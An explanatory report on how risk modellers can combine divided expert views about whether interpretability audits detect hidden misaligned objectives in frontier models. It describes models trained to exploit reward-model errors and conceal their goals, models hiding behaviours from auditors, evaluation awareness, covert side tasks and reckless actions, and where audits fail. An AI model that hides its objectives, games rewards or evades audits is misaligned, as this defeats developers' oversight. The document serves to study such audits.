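# Combining divided expert opinion on whether interpretability audits will detect hidden objectives in frontier AI models

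## Interpretability audits and the detection probability

An interpretability audit is an investigation that uses interpretability tools, often alongside other methods, to find out whether an AI model has a hidden misaligned objective. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, not just its outputs. A hidden misaligned objective is a goal that a model pursues against its developers' intent and does not reveal when asked. Audits matter most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because a hidden objective could do the most damage in them.

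Some experts expect audits to catch most hidden objectives in frontier models, and others expect them to miss most. This disagreement is a problem for quantitative risk models, which work out the chances along a path from a hazard to a harm. Before the experts agree, such a model already needs a value for the chance that an audit catches a hidden objective.

### What an audit consists of

Ordinary safety testing checks whether a model ever behaves badly. A model that can tell how its testers grade it might pass by behaving well for the wrong reasons, so an audit tries to find out why it behaves as it does. Anthropic's research summary *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test case built from one of its own Claude models. Researchers taught the model that reward models, the automated graders that score a chatbot's answers during training, make 52 errors, such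 as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those errors and never admit why. The finished model would add chocolate to a sushi recipe and explain, vaguely, that it added depth of flavour, when its actual goal was a high score. This was a planted objective, one the researchers had put there themselves so that they could mark an auditor's answer right or wrong.

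Auditors can start by chatting with such a model and listing its odd answers. Next they try to get around its training to hide its objective. They can write the first words of its reply, or have it write the user's side of the conversation. Anthropic found that the model did not hide its objective in the same way when it wrote the user's side.

The auditors then examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that encode its intermediate state as it processes text. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so the auditors use a sparse autoencoder to split them into features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They run the model on the odd recipe and look for active features that seem unrelated to it. In the chocolate case, they found features about reward-model errors among the features about cooking. A suspicious feature proves little by itself,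 so the auditors switch it off and on to see whether it causes the odd behaviour. If they have the training data, they search it for documents that could have taught the model its goal. Finally, they either report an objective, which flags the model, or report that they found none, which passes it as clean.

Companies already use such tools on frontier models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which one describes an activation in words and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. An auditor can then read text instead of a list of numbers. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

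### Why nobody can measure the success rate directly

To measure how often audits detect hidden objectives in frontier models, one would need to audit a set of models that have them and count how many are flagged. Nobody can assemble that set, because nobody knows which real models have hidden objectives. Counting flags in the audits that companies already run does not help much. A flag can lead to more investigation and perhaps to confirmation, but a clean report looks the same whether the model has no hidden objective or the audit missed it, so nobody can count the misses.

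Besides having few known cases to test on, researchers have trouble establishing whether a model is being deceptive, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). Testing any method that predicts when an AI system is being strategically deceptive requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and a false statement from a model is not enough to justify either label. The model may have been playing a role that the prompt suggested, the prompt may have changed what the model believes, or the statement may be a trained reflex, which is the likely explanation for a model that learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think that deliberately trained test models are useful but have much the same problem, since researchers can know what went into the training without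 knowing what the model believes or wants.

That objection is weaker for the chocolate model, which also exploited reward-model errors left out of its training, as one would expect if it had learned a goal rather than a reflex. But this is one model, and researchers gave it its goal.

Studying behaviour alone does not remove the need for proxies. In *How we measure alignment*, which covers mostly behavioural methods, OpenAI accepts that nobody can put a model in every possible environment and that developers therefore rely on proxies. The nearest proxy for a hidden objective is a planted one, and it takes judgement to decide how far results from planted objectives apply to real ones.

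### What the detection probability depends on

The detection probability, d, is the chance that a specified audit flags a model, given that the model has a hidden misaligned objective. The miss probability is 1 − d. A full specification fixes the kind of objective, the model, the tools, the auditors' access, and the false-alarm rate f, which is the chance that the same audit flags a model that has no hidden misaligned objective. Written out:

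d = P(audit flags the model | hidden objective of this kind, this model, these tools, this access, a flagging rule with false-alarm rate f)

Results on planted behaviours suggest how far d can move when these conditions change. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and set an AI agent to audit them. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are closer to habits than to objectives. With only a chat interface, the agent identified a concealed concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Success also varied with the training method, from an average across tools of 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. These groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had instilled them and had trained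 the models not to confess them. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best prompting tool added, and 22.3% with a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty. These figures all come from one base model, so they leave out any differences between base models.

Access can matter as much. In Anthropic's exercise, only one of four teams failed, and it was the team without the training data. One team is weak evidence, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from it, but an outside auditor who can only chat with the model is plainly running a different audit from an in-house team that has the training data.

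Suppose two experts have read the *AuditBench* results and agree about all of them, and someone asks them whether audits find hidden behaviours. One answers 87%, thinking of the easiest group of models and the best tool. The other answers 22%, thinking of the hardest group and an average tool. Both answers are correct, but a risk modeller who writes down only the two numbers has recorded a deep disagreement that doesn't exist.

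The false-alarm rate belongs in the definition because anyone can reach d = 1 by flagging every model. Lowering the bar for suspicion raises both d and f, so a value of d is almost meaningless without its f. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. That rule is reasonable for comparing tools, but in a real audit of a model with nothing to hide, the ten guesses would all be false leads. All 56 of their models have a planted behaviour, so their success rates are evidence about d but do not measure f. They did notice that under the honesty tool, models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, which is a warning sign of false alarms.

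### Luck in one audit and uncertainty about d

An audit's outcome can vary even when all the conditions are fixed. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times against each model with each tool. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found one model's concealed bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs. Someone who knew for certain that d was 0.5 for that audit would still not know whether the next run would find the bias. With frontier models, people do not know d either. More trials on known cases would narrow the uncertainty about d, but chance would still affect the result of any single run.

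The distinction starts to matter when a risk model applies the same audit more than once. Suppose one person is sure that d is 0.5, and another thinks that d is either 0.1 or 0.9, with even odds. Both see a 50% chance that the audit catches one model with a hidden objective. Given two such models, the first person puts the chance of missing both at 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The second puts it at 41%, the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, because an audit that is poor for one model is also poor for the other.

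A risk model therefore needs a whole distribution for d, often a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1) at d = x. Its mean is a/(a+b), and for a given mean the curve gets narrower as a+b grows. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses beta distributions for every probability in its models. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range, and a curve is then fitted to the answers. The curve represents the expert's uncertainty about the probability and does not include the randomness of individual outcomes.

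Murray and his co-authors prefer the Beta family because it puts no weight on impossible values below 0 or above 1, can be heavily skewed in either direction, and is easy to update. After s detections and m misses, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a+s, b+m). This rule also makes a and b easier to interpret. Beta(1, 1) treats every value of d as equally likely, and a person who started there and then saw 17 detections and one miss would hold Beta(18, 2).

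### Where d enters a risk model

Murray and colleagues calculate risk from how often a dangerous chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. They have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks but intend it to cover loss of control over AI too. In a chain that starts with a hidden objective, an audit is one of the steps that can stop the harm. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden misaligned objective, and let d be the probability that the audit detects such an objective if it exists. The probability that the objective exists and the audit misses it is then p(1−d).

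After the audit has come back clean, the risk model needs the probability that the model has a hidden objective all the same. Bayes' theorem gives it:

P(hidden objective | clean audit) = p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)(1−f)]

The top of the fraction is the probability that the model has a hidden objective and the audit misses it. The bottom adds (1−p)(1−f), the probability that the model has no hidden objective and the audit rightly passes it. Those are the only two ways to get a clean report, so the fraction is the share of clean reports that are wrong. If d is 1, the share is zero. If d equals f, the audit flags models with and without a hidden objective at the same rate, so a clean report leaves the probability at p. A clean audit multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by (1−d)/(1−f), which is close to the miss probability, 1−d, when false alarms are rare.

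Developers already reason this way in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. It also claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists among its limitations that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. In April 2026 Anthropic had written of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not believe the model's deception capabilities were great enough to invalidate the company's evidence. These are judgements that the miss probability is low enough for a clean result to count, but none of them states that probability as a number.

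A quantitative model needs a number for the probability that an audit will detect a hidden objective, and for now that number must come largely from experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists to compare the possible sources. Benchmarks are better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how likely harm is, and incident records are patchy. Expert judgement is workable, but it is slow to collect and prone to bias, and experts struggle without data to calibrate on. The paper describes selecting and combining these sources in a principled way as an open problem.

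The problem is easiest to see with two experts, an optimist and a pessimist. These labels describe only their views on d for frontier models, not their views on AI in general. Both have answered the same fully specified question, so their disagreement doesn't come from interpreting it differently. The optimist's distribution for d is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 0.9 and 90% of its probability between 0.77 and 0.98. The pessimist's is Beta(2, 18), with a mean of 0.1 and 90% of its probability between 0.02 and 0.23. These numbers are illustrative, not survey results, and are symmetric to keep the arithmetic simple.

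Each expert is somewhat unsure of the detection probability d but almost certain that the other expert is wrong. The optimist gives odds of roughly 1 in 26,000 that d is below one half, and the pessimist gives the same odds that it is above. If false alarms are rare, a clean audit reduces the optimist's odds of a hidden objective by about 90%, but the pessimist's by only about 10%.

A risk model with a single input for the detection probability, d, cannot use both experts' views as they stand, so the modeller must decide whether and how to combine them. The midpoint, 0.5, lies far outside the range that either expert finds plausible. The modeller could average the two distributions, multiply them, or keep each expert as a separate model and let evidence shift the weight between them. The modeller could also leave the views separate and report two risk estimates.

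## Why some experts expect audits to work on frontier models and others do not

Experts on both sides have mostly read the same research. They disagree about how far to trust interpretability tools, and above all about whether a test model with a planted objective is a good stand-in for a frontier model that picked up an objective in ordinary training.

### The case for success

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the audit tool he hopes for to an MRI scanner. It would check state-of-the-art models and have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, and he sets Anthropic a nearer goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

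He wants to look inside models because behaviour is poor evidence about deception. He compares asking a model whether it deceives people to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. Optimists add that a model can choose its words much more easily than it can fake the computations behind them.

To get from there to a high d, an expert must also believe that a hidden objective leaves traces in the model's activations, that auditors will have tools that can find those traces, and that the tools will improve fast enough to keep up with the models.

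The claim about traces has the best support. A model that pursues a goal has to work out what serves that goal, and an auditor can record all the activations in which it does so. The features about reward-model errors in the chocolate model are one example. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) found traces of a hidden intention even in answers that looked ordinary. Amram told a small open model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and so should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change, and Amram filtered out any answers that looked harmful or odd. The base model, the version from before the model's training as an assistant, then gave each remaining answer a probability under two descriptions of its author, one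 secretly harmful and one ordinary. Over batches of 30 answers, this method ranked the secretly harmful batch above the ordinary one 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers and scored 48%, about chance.

Amram's method reads a model's outputs, not its internals. But an intention can affect a model's choice of words only through the model's computations, so it must leave a trace there too. The result is weaker evidence about objectives learned in training, because the instruction was in the model's prompt the whole time. A learned objective might be inactive on most text, and an auditor who looked only at ordinary text would then find nothing. Amram also had to supply a description of the intention, which an auditor would not have at the start.

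It is less certain that tools can find the traces. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that they can turn features up or down and watch what changes. They have also begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that carry out reasoning in steps. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active and then one for Austin. Yet Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, which would make 30 million at most 3% of the total. An optimist can reply that auditors don't need to find every feature, because an objective that affects much of a model's behaviour should show up in many places and they only need to find it in one.

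Amodei is least sure about the pace. He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and he thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. His April 2025 forecast of five to ten years for the MRI scanner puts it between 2030 and 2035. If both forecasts are right, the most capable models will arrive several years before the scanner. So a person can share Amodei's hopes for the method and still set d low for the frontier models of the next few years.

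### The case for failure

Neel Nanda, who does interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to find this argument convincing. He now doubts that any current method, whether it examines a model's internals or only its behaviour, will lead to highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks people who make the usual argument for interpretability scrutinise its flaws less strictly than those of behavioural tests. He still values interpretability as one layer among several imperfect ones, because its errors should differ from those of behavioural tests, so each may catch what the other misses. He is also unsure of his forecast, since large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs that he cannot foresee.

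Amodei and Nanda contradict each other less than it seems. "Most model problems" could mean a d of 0.6, and a d of 0.9 is still far short of 99.9%, so an expert who put d at 0.9 could agree with both. Their arguments are useful to a risk modeller, but neither includes a value for d, and it would be a mistake to read Beta(18, 2) into one and Beta(2, 18) into the other.

One reason for doubt is that the tools are noisy. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activations, and the labels people give its features are approximate too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026) reports that in 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. It also reports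 that using the features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. This noise can cause both false alarms and misses.

Proving that something is absent is harder still. An auditor can test an objective that the search turns up, but if it turns up nothing, the auditor has to ask how much of the model it covered. Someone who understood 99% of a model would still not know what the last 1% does. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (October 2026) quotes Chris Olah, one of the founders of both the field and Anthropic, as suggesting that much of what goes on in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". One reply is that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run that part and leave out the rest, but nobody is close to understanding a frontier model that well. This objection rules out proof, but it matters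 less for a risk model, which could make good use of a d of 0.7 if there were some reason to believe that figure.

It is hard to show that audits will work on frontier models, because researchers can build and tune their tools only on planted objectives. If those are easier to find than objectives that arise in training, the tools will seem more effective than they are, and researchers will get no feedback that reveals the error.

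### Audits of models with planted objectives

Three of the four teams in Anthropic's exercise found the chocolate model's objective, and all three had access to the training data. According to Amodei, some of them used interpretability tools productively. But they might have succeeded without those tools by searching the training data, so it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed.

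Optimists take the exercise to show that people who start with no idea what is wrong with a model can work it out if they have the access a developer has. Pessimists will answer that this was one model with one objective, and that the researchers had taught it about reward-model errors with documents that the teams could search. No one would have written such documents for an objective that arose by accident. Optimists can also point to an auditing game, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which auditors with only black-box access (they could query the models but not look inside) failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. This is some evidence that examining behaviour alone is not enough, though it does not show that looking inside the models would have worked.

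Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* avoids this by using an AI agent, which starts afresh on every run. The researchers trained half of the test models on documents describing the model as having the hidden behaviour, and the other half on chat transcripts demonstrating it. At first, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others. After the stronger method, the rates were about 2% and 1% respectively.

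The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. Prompting tools that it had to operate by itself made almost no difference, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0% against 35.5% for chat alone. When a second AI model wrote varied prompts for the same tools, the rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. None of this involved looking inside the models. For the five interpretability tools, the average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the test model:

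| Training of the test models | Success with an interpretability tool, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Documents, milder training against confession | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Transcripts, milder training against confession | Less than 1 point apart (both about 34%) |
| Documents, stronger training against confession | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts, stronger training against confession | 3.8 points lower |

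The four groups are the same size, so the average effect of the interpretability tools over the whole benchmark was within about half a point of zero. Part of the reason is that the tool that steers models towards honesty did much worse than chat alone. The figures imply that the other four interpretability tools averaged about three points better than chat alone, which is still a small gain. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

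Interpretability tools helped more in some cases than their averages suggest. With chat alone, the agent identified the concealed bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. The sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by drawing the agent's attention to features about AI governance. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14, but two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. None of the interpretability tools helped with another model, which gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model kept inventing users from Anthropic.

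Some tools did much better when tested alone than when the agent used them. For the tests alone, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool on each model and asked a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. This is easier than auditing, because the judge can compare the output with the right answer, while an auditor has to think of the answer. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

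The agent wasted good tools in other ways too. In two thirds of the runs that offered a text-completion tool, the agent never used it. When it had a tool that supplied summaries of earlier automated tests, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and half of those runs were spent checking ideas from the summaries.

For a risk modeller, this means that d depends on the auditor as well as on the tool's accuracy. Leaving aside objectives that the auditor would have found without the tool, d is the chance that the tool turns up evidence multiplied by the chance that the auditor draws the right conclusion from it. For example, if a hypothetical tool turns up evidence in 90% of cases and the auditor interprets that evidence correctly half the time, d is 0.45.

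Optimists can fairly argue that this gap will shrink because the evidence was available and a better auditor would have used it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. Pessimists can point to the bottom half of the table. Interpretability tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, and they hindered audits of the models that were best at concealment. I think *AuditBench* gives more reason for optimism about audits than about interpretability. The best results came from prompting, so an expert could expect little from interpretability tools and still set d for a whole audit well above 0.1.

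### Audits of frontier models

With frontier models, auditors mostly use internal evidence to check whether they can trust the behavioural results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents its analyses of the model's internals as part of its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers had earlier investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored a suspicious 0% on a measure of misalignment. When they edited its activations by subtracting a direction associated with being evaluated, the score rose to 8%.

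That is about as good an example as optimists have. Auditors examined a frontier model's activations and, by changing them, changed the result of a test. But changing activations can also create new behaviour, as it did when *AuditBench* models produced false confessions of misalignment, so the 8% may not be the true figure either.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness meant that the internal readings linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating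 the situation as a test. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical LessWrong post, cites these figures and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Optimists think the tools detect states of mind, or something like them, that a transcript alone might not reveal. Pessimists question whether the 43% figure is right, because there are no known correct answers for Mythos 5.2 to check it against, and a reading can fit a plausible story about the model without being correct. Even if both sides accept the figure as roughly right, they can draw opposite lessons from it, because a model that often detects that it is being tested makes every behavioural result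 less informative, and audits rely on those results too.

The overall ratings also don't show how much interpretability adds. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Interpretability research was one of four sources for that rating, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. The assessment of Mythos 5.1 is also ambiguous. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored the model's use inside the company, but it also found the model to be among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An expert with a d of 0.9 and one with a d of 0.1 would both have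 expected a clean report on a model with no hidden objective.

### Progress towards the 2027 aim

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities since Amodei set his aim. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but has turned over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now looks for misalignment that models do not put into words, and for the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith, Nanda and six other colleagues, described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use.

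This gives pessimists some support, because two leading teams now put less priority on fully understanding a model, which was the most direct way to show that it has no hidden objective. But Lindsey gives reasons that optimists would welcome. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so auditors who only read what a model writes may miss more. Recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, have also created a need for investigators who can work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

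Neither reason is evidence that d is high. A tool can be needed and still not work, and an investigator who starts from a known incident has an easier job than an auditor who does not know whether there is anything to find.

The tools are nonetheless improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents midway through its computation. In their tests, it detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work a colleague shares at a lab meeting. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the bolder claim that neural networks are much easier to read than the field had believed. He estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles",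 the units he counted, have one main function.

Some people at OpenAI called Cammarata's claim a major moment in scientific history, but an observer quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything* found interpretability researchers much less enthusiastic. Thezvi considers the work important but does not expect it to solve interpretability soon. Hyperdimensional likewise describes the field as very far from solved. If Cammarata is right, auditors will more easily identify what each part of a model does, but they will still have to recognise an objective spread across many neurons. The agent in *AuditBench* often failed at that kind of step even when it had readable features.

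As of December 2026, Amodei's aim looks unmet. Lindsey presents improving, evaluating and deploying tools that monitor a model's internals as urgent work still to do, and in *AuditBench* such tools gave a clear average gain only on the easiest models. The aim could still be met during 2027, but an expert who expects that is forecasting research progress and should give a different d for an audit today than for one a year from now.

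### Whether success on planted objectives carries over

Pessimists have reason to think that planted objectives are too easy to detect. Researchers usually plant one by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, and they accept that their models may therefore be easier to audit than ones in which a problem emerges more diffusely. Success was also fragile in their own tests, where changing only the training methods cut the average success rate by more than half. Frontier models are trained differently from all four of their recipes, and they say that nobody knows which recipe comes closest.

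Optimists have some good replies. Many of the planted behaviours are minor habits, such as becoming more peppy as a conversation goes on. A serious misaligned objective would have to influence plans and decisions across many situations, which should give auditors more to find. Researchers also trained the test models not to confess, and a real model might lack that training. Finally, interpretability might do better relative to prompting on frontier models, because companies put far more work into what their models say than researchers put into a test model, so a frontier model's answers may be a worse guide to its objectives. This last argument supports interpretability more than it supports a high d, since it also implies that the prompting tools, which did best in *AuditBench*, would do worse.

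Anthropic seems cautious about evidence from planted objectives. In its August 2026 risk report, it argues that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models. Its experience with adversarially designed training processes is closer to this kind of evidence, and from that experience it concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

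A finding about behavioural tests suggests a position between the two camps. OpenAI compared how models behaved in tests with how they behaved in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Yet the models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests gave roughly the right ranking but the wrong rates. If audits work the same way, experiments on planted objectives can show which tools are better than others without showing what d is for a frontier model. That would be enough for a developer choosing a tool, but not for a risk model, which requires a value for d.

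The main dispute is therefore whether success on planted objectives carries over to real ones in frontier models. An optimist who sees auditors find nine out of ten planted objectives will set d near 0.9 for a frontier model. A pessimist can accept the same result and still leave d near 0.1, because the pessimist thinks finding planted objectives is a different and easier task. More experiments of the same kind would make both more certain about how well audits detect planted objectives, but might barely change their estimates of d for frontier models.

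## How divided experts are, and how to ask them

The running example has two experts whose values of d are far apart. There isn't much evidence on whether real experts are divided like this. Two surveys covered closely related questions, but neither collected values of d.

### What the surveys asked

The more direct of the two is *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, published in July 2026 by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. CaML asked how far people agreed that "deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to work out, step by step, how a model computes its answers. CaML used "deceptive AIs" to mean AIs that are trying to hide features of themselves from humans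 and operators, and told voters to think about roughly the next two years.

In a vote open to Effective Altruism Forum users, 84% of voters agreed. A panel of 14 researchers answered privately on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). CaML reports that their average was +0.4, close to neutral, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

The panel is a poor sample of people who know the tools. It included the blogger Scott Alexander, Oscar Horta of Animal Ethics and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Howie Lempel, commenting on the results, counted about half the panellists as working mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering. CaML accepted the point and now describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Only two or three panellists seem to work on interpretability. Raphael Sarfati is at Goodfire, and Javier Ferrando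 of Amazon has published in the field. The possible third is Cameron Holmes, who shares a name with a co-author of a 2025 interpretability paper that Sheshadri and colleagues cite.

The 84% is the share of voters who agreed at all, not a miss probability of 0.84. An optimist with a d of 0.9 expects one hidden objective in ten to get past the audit, and so could agree that deceptive AIs "will be able to hide" things. One voter complained that the statement did not even include "most of the time", and thought it overwhelmingly likely that an AI would manage it at least once. CaML replied that complete disagreement would mean confidence that interpretability will more or less solve the problem of detecting deception. Another voter objected that the answer depends on how good the AI and the tools are. The statement also left out everything else that auditors use, such as prompting and searches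 of the training data.

The second survey reached people who knew the research better, but its questions were further from d. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a study led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI safety and security research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated only areas they knew, from 1 to 5, for importance and for tractability. Two of the areas concern interpretability tools directly:

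| Area | Importance: mean, variance, raters | Tractability: mean, variance, raters |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43, 2.95, 7 | 3.17, 2.17, 6 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38, 0.55, 8 | 4.00, 0.33, 7 |

Feature and circuit analysis, which covers finding features and circuits and using them to steer models, had the second-highest combined variance of the 76 areas with enough ratings. Validating and applying interpretability methods was among the five areas with the strongest consensus. Both areas belong to the same survey category, so largely the same few people probably rated both. If so, they disagreed about the value of feature and circuit analysis but agreed that researchers should test whether such methods work.

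Neither rating is a forecast of d. Importance meant how far harm would fall if researchers solved the area's main problems, so an expert who expects researchers to fail could still rate the area's importance a 5. Tractability meant whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress, which could happen while d stayed low. One respondent's comment on a neighbouring area, detecting latent capabilities, is more relevant to the dispute. The respondent thought it may be feasible to detect capabilities that researchers already suspect, but much harder to find ones that nobody anticipated.

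### Whether the experts are polarized

If experts are polarized, their answers should form two groups with few in between. A large variance hints at this, but judging what counts as large requires a comparison. If equal numbers of people choose each answer on a five-point scale, the squared distances from the middle are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance is their average, 2. On CaML's eleven-point scale, the same calculation gives a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. If half the people chose one end and half the other, the variance on the five-point scale would be 4 and the standard deviation on CaML's scale would be 5.

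The CaML panel's variance of 2.6 is below the variance for an even spread. The importance ratings for feature and circuit analysis have a variance of 2.95, which is above it, but there are only seven of them. If seven people picked their ratings at random, the variance would be at least that high about 12% of the time. With 76 areas in the survey, a few would probably look this divided by chance.

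The standard deviation also doesn't show how the answers were distributed. CaML's mean and standard deviation could come from seven panellists between −3 and −2 and seven between +2 and +4, or from eight within one point of neutral and six scattered out to both ends. CaML, which plotted the individual answers, calls the panel "more evenly split" than the community. It uses the phrase "two opposing camps" for a different question, about whether AI safety researchers neglect non-human suffering.

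The IAPS samples are so small that the possible ratings can be worked out from the means and variances. For the importance of feature and circuit analysis, only two sets fit: 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5. Neither set contains a 3, so opinion does look split into two groups. For tractability, the ratings were either 2, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5. The first set looks like two groups and the second is close to an even spread, yet they have the same mean and variance.

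Even a clear gap between two groups would not show that experts are as divided as the optimist and the pessimist in the running example, who are each almost certain that the other is wrong, because respondents to both surveys gave single answers with no range around them. A panellist who chose 0 might have had a considered view in the middle or no idea at all, and CaML acknowledges that it cannot tell which. The surveys are evidence that informed people disagree about interpretability, but not that they form two camps with narrow, widely separated distributions for d. The running example is therefore best treated as a hard test for methods of combining expert opinions.

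### Asking for d directly

Someone would have to ask experts for their estimates of d to learn how divided they are. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no structured elicitation of d, meaning a documented procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts. One may exist elsewhere, for example on a forum or inside a company.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) would be a suitable way to question the experts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. Experts first study the questions and answer them privately. They then see and discuss one another's answers before answering privately again. An analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

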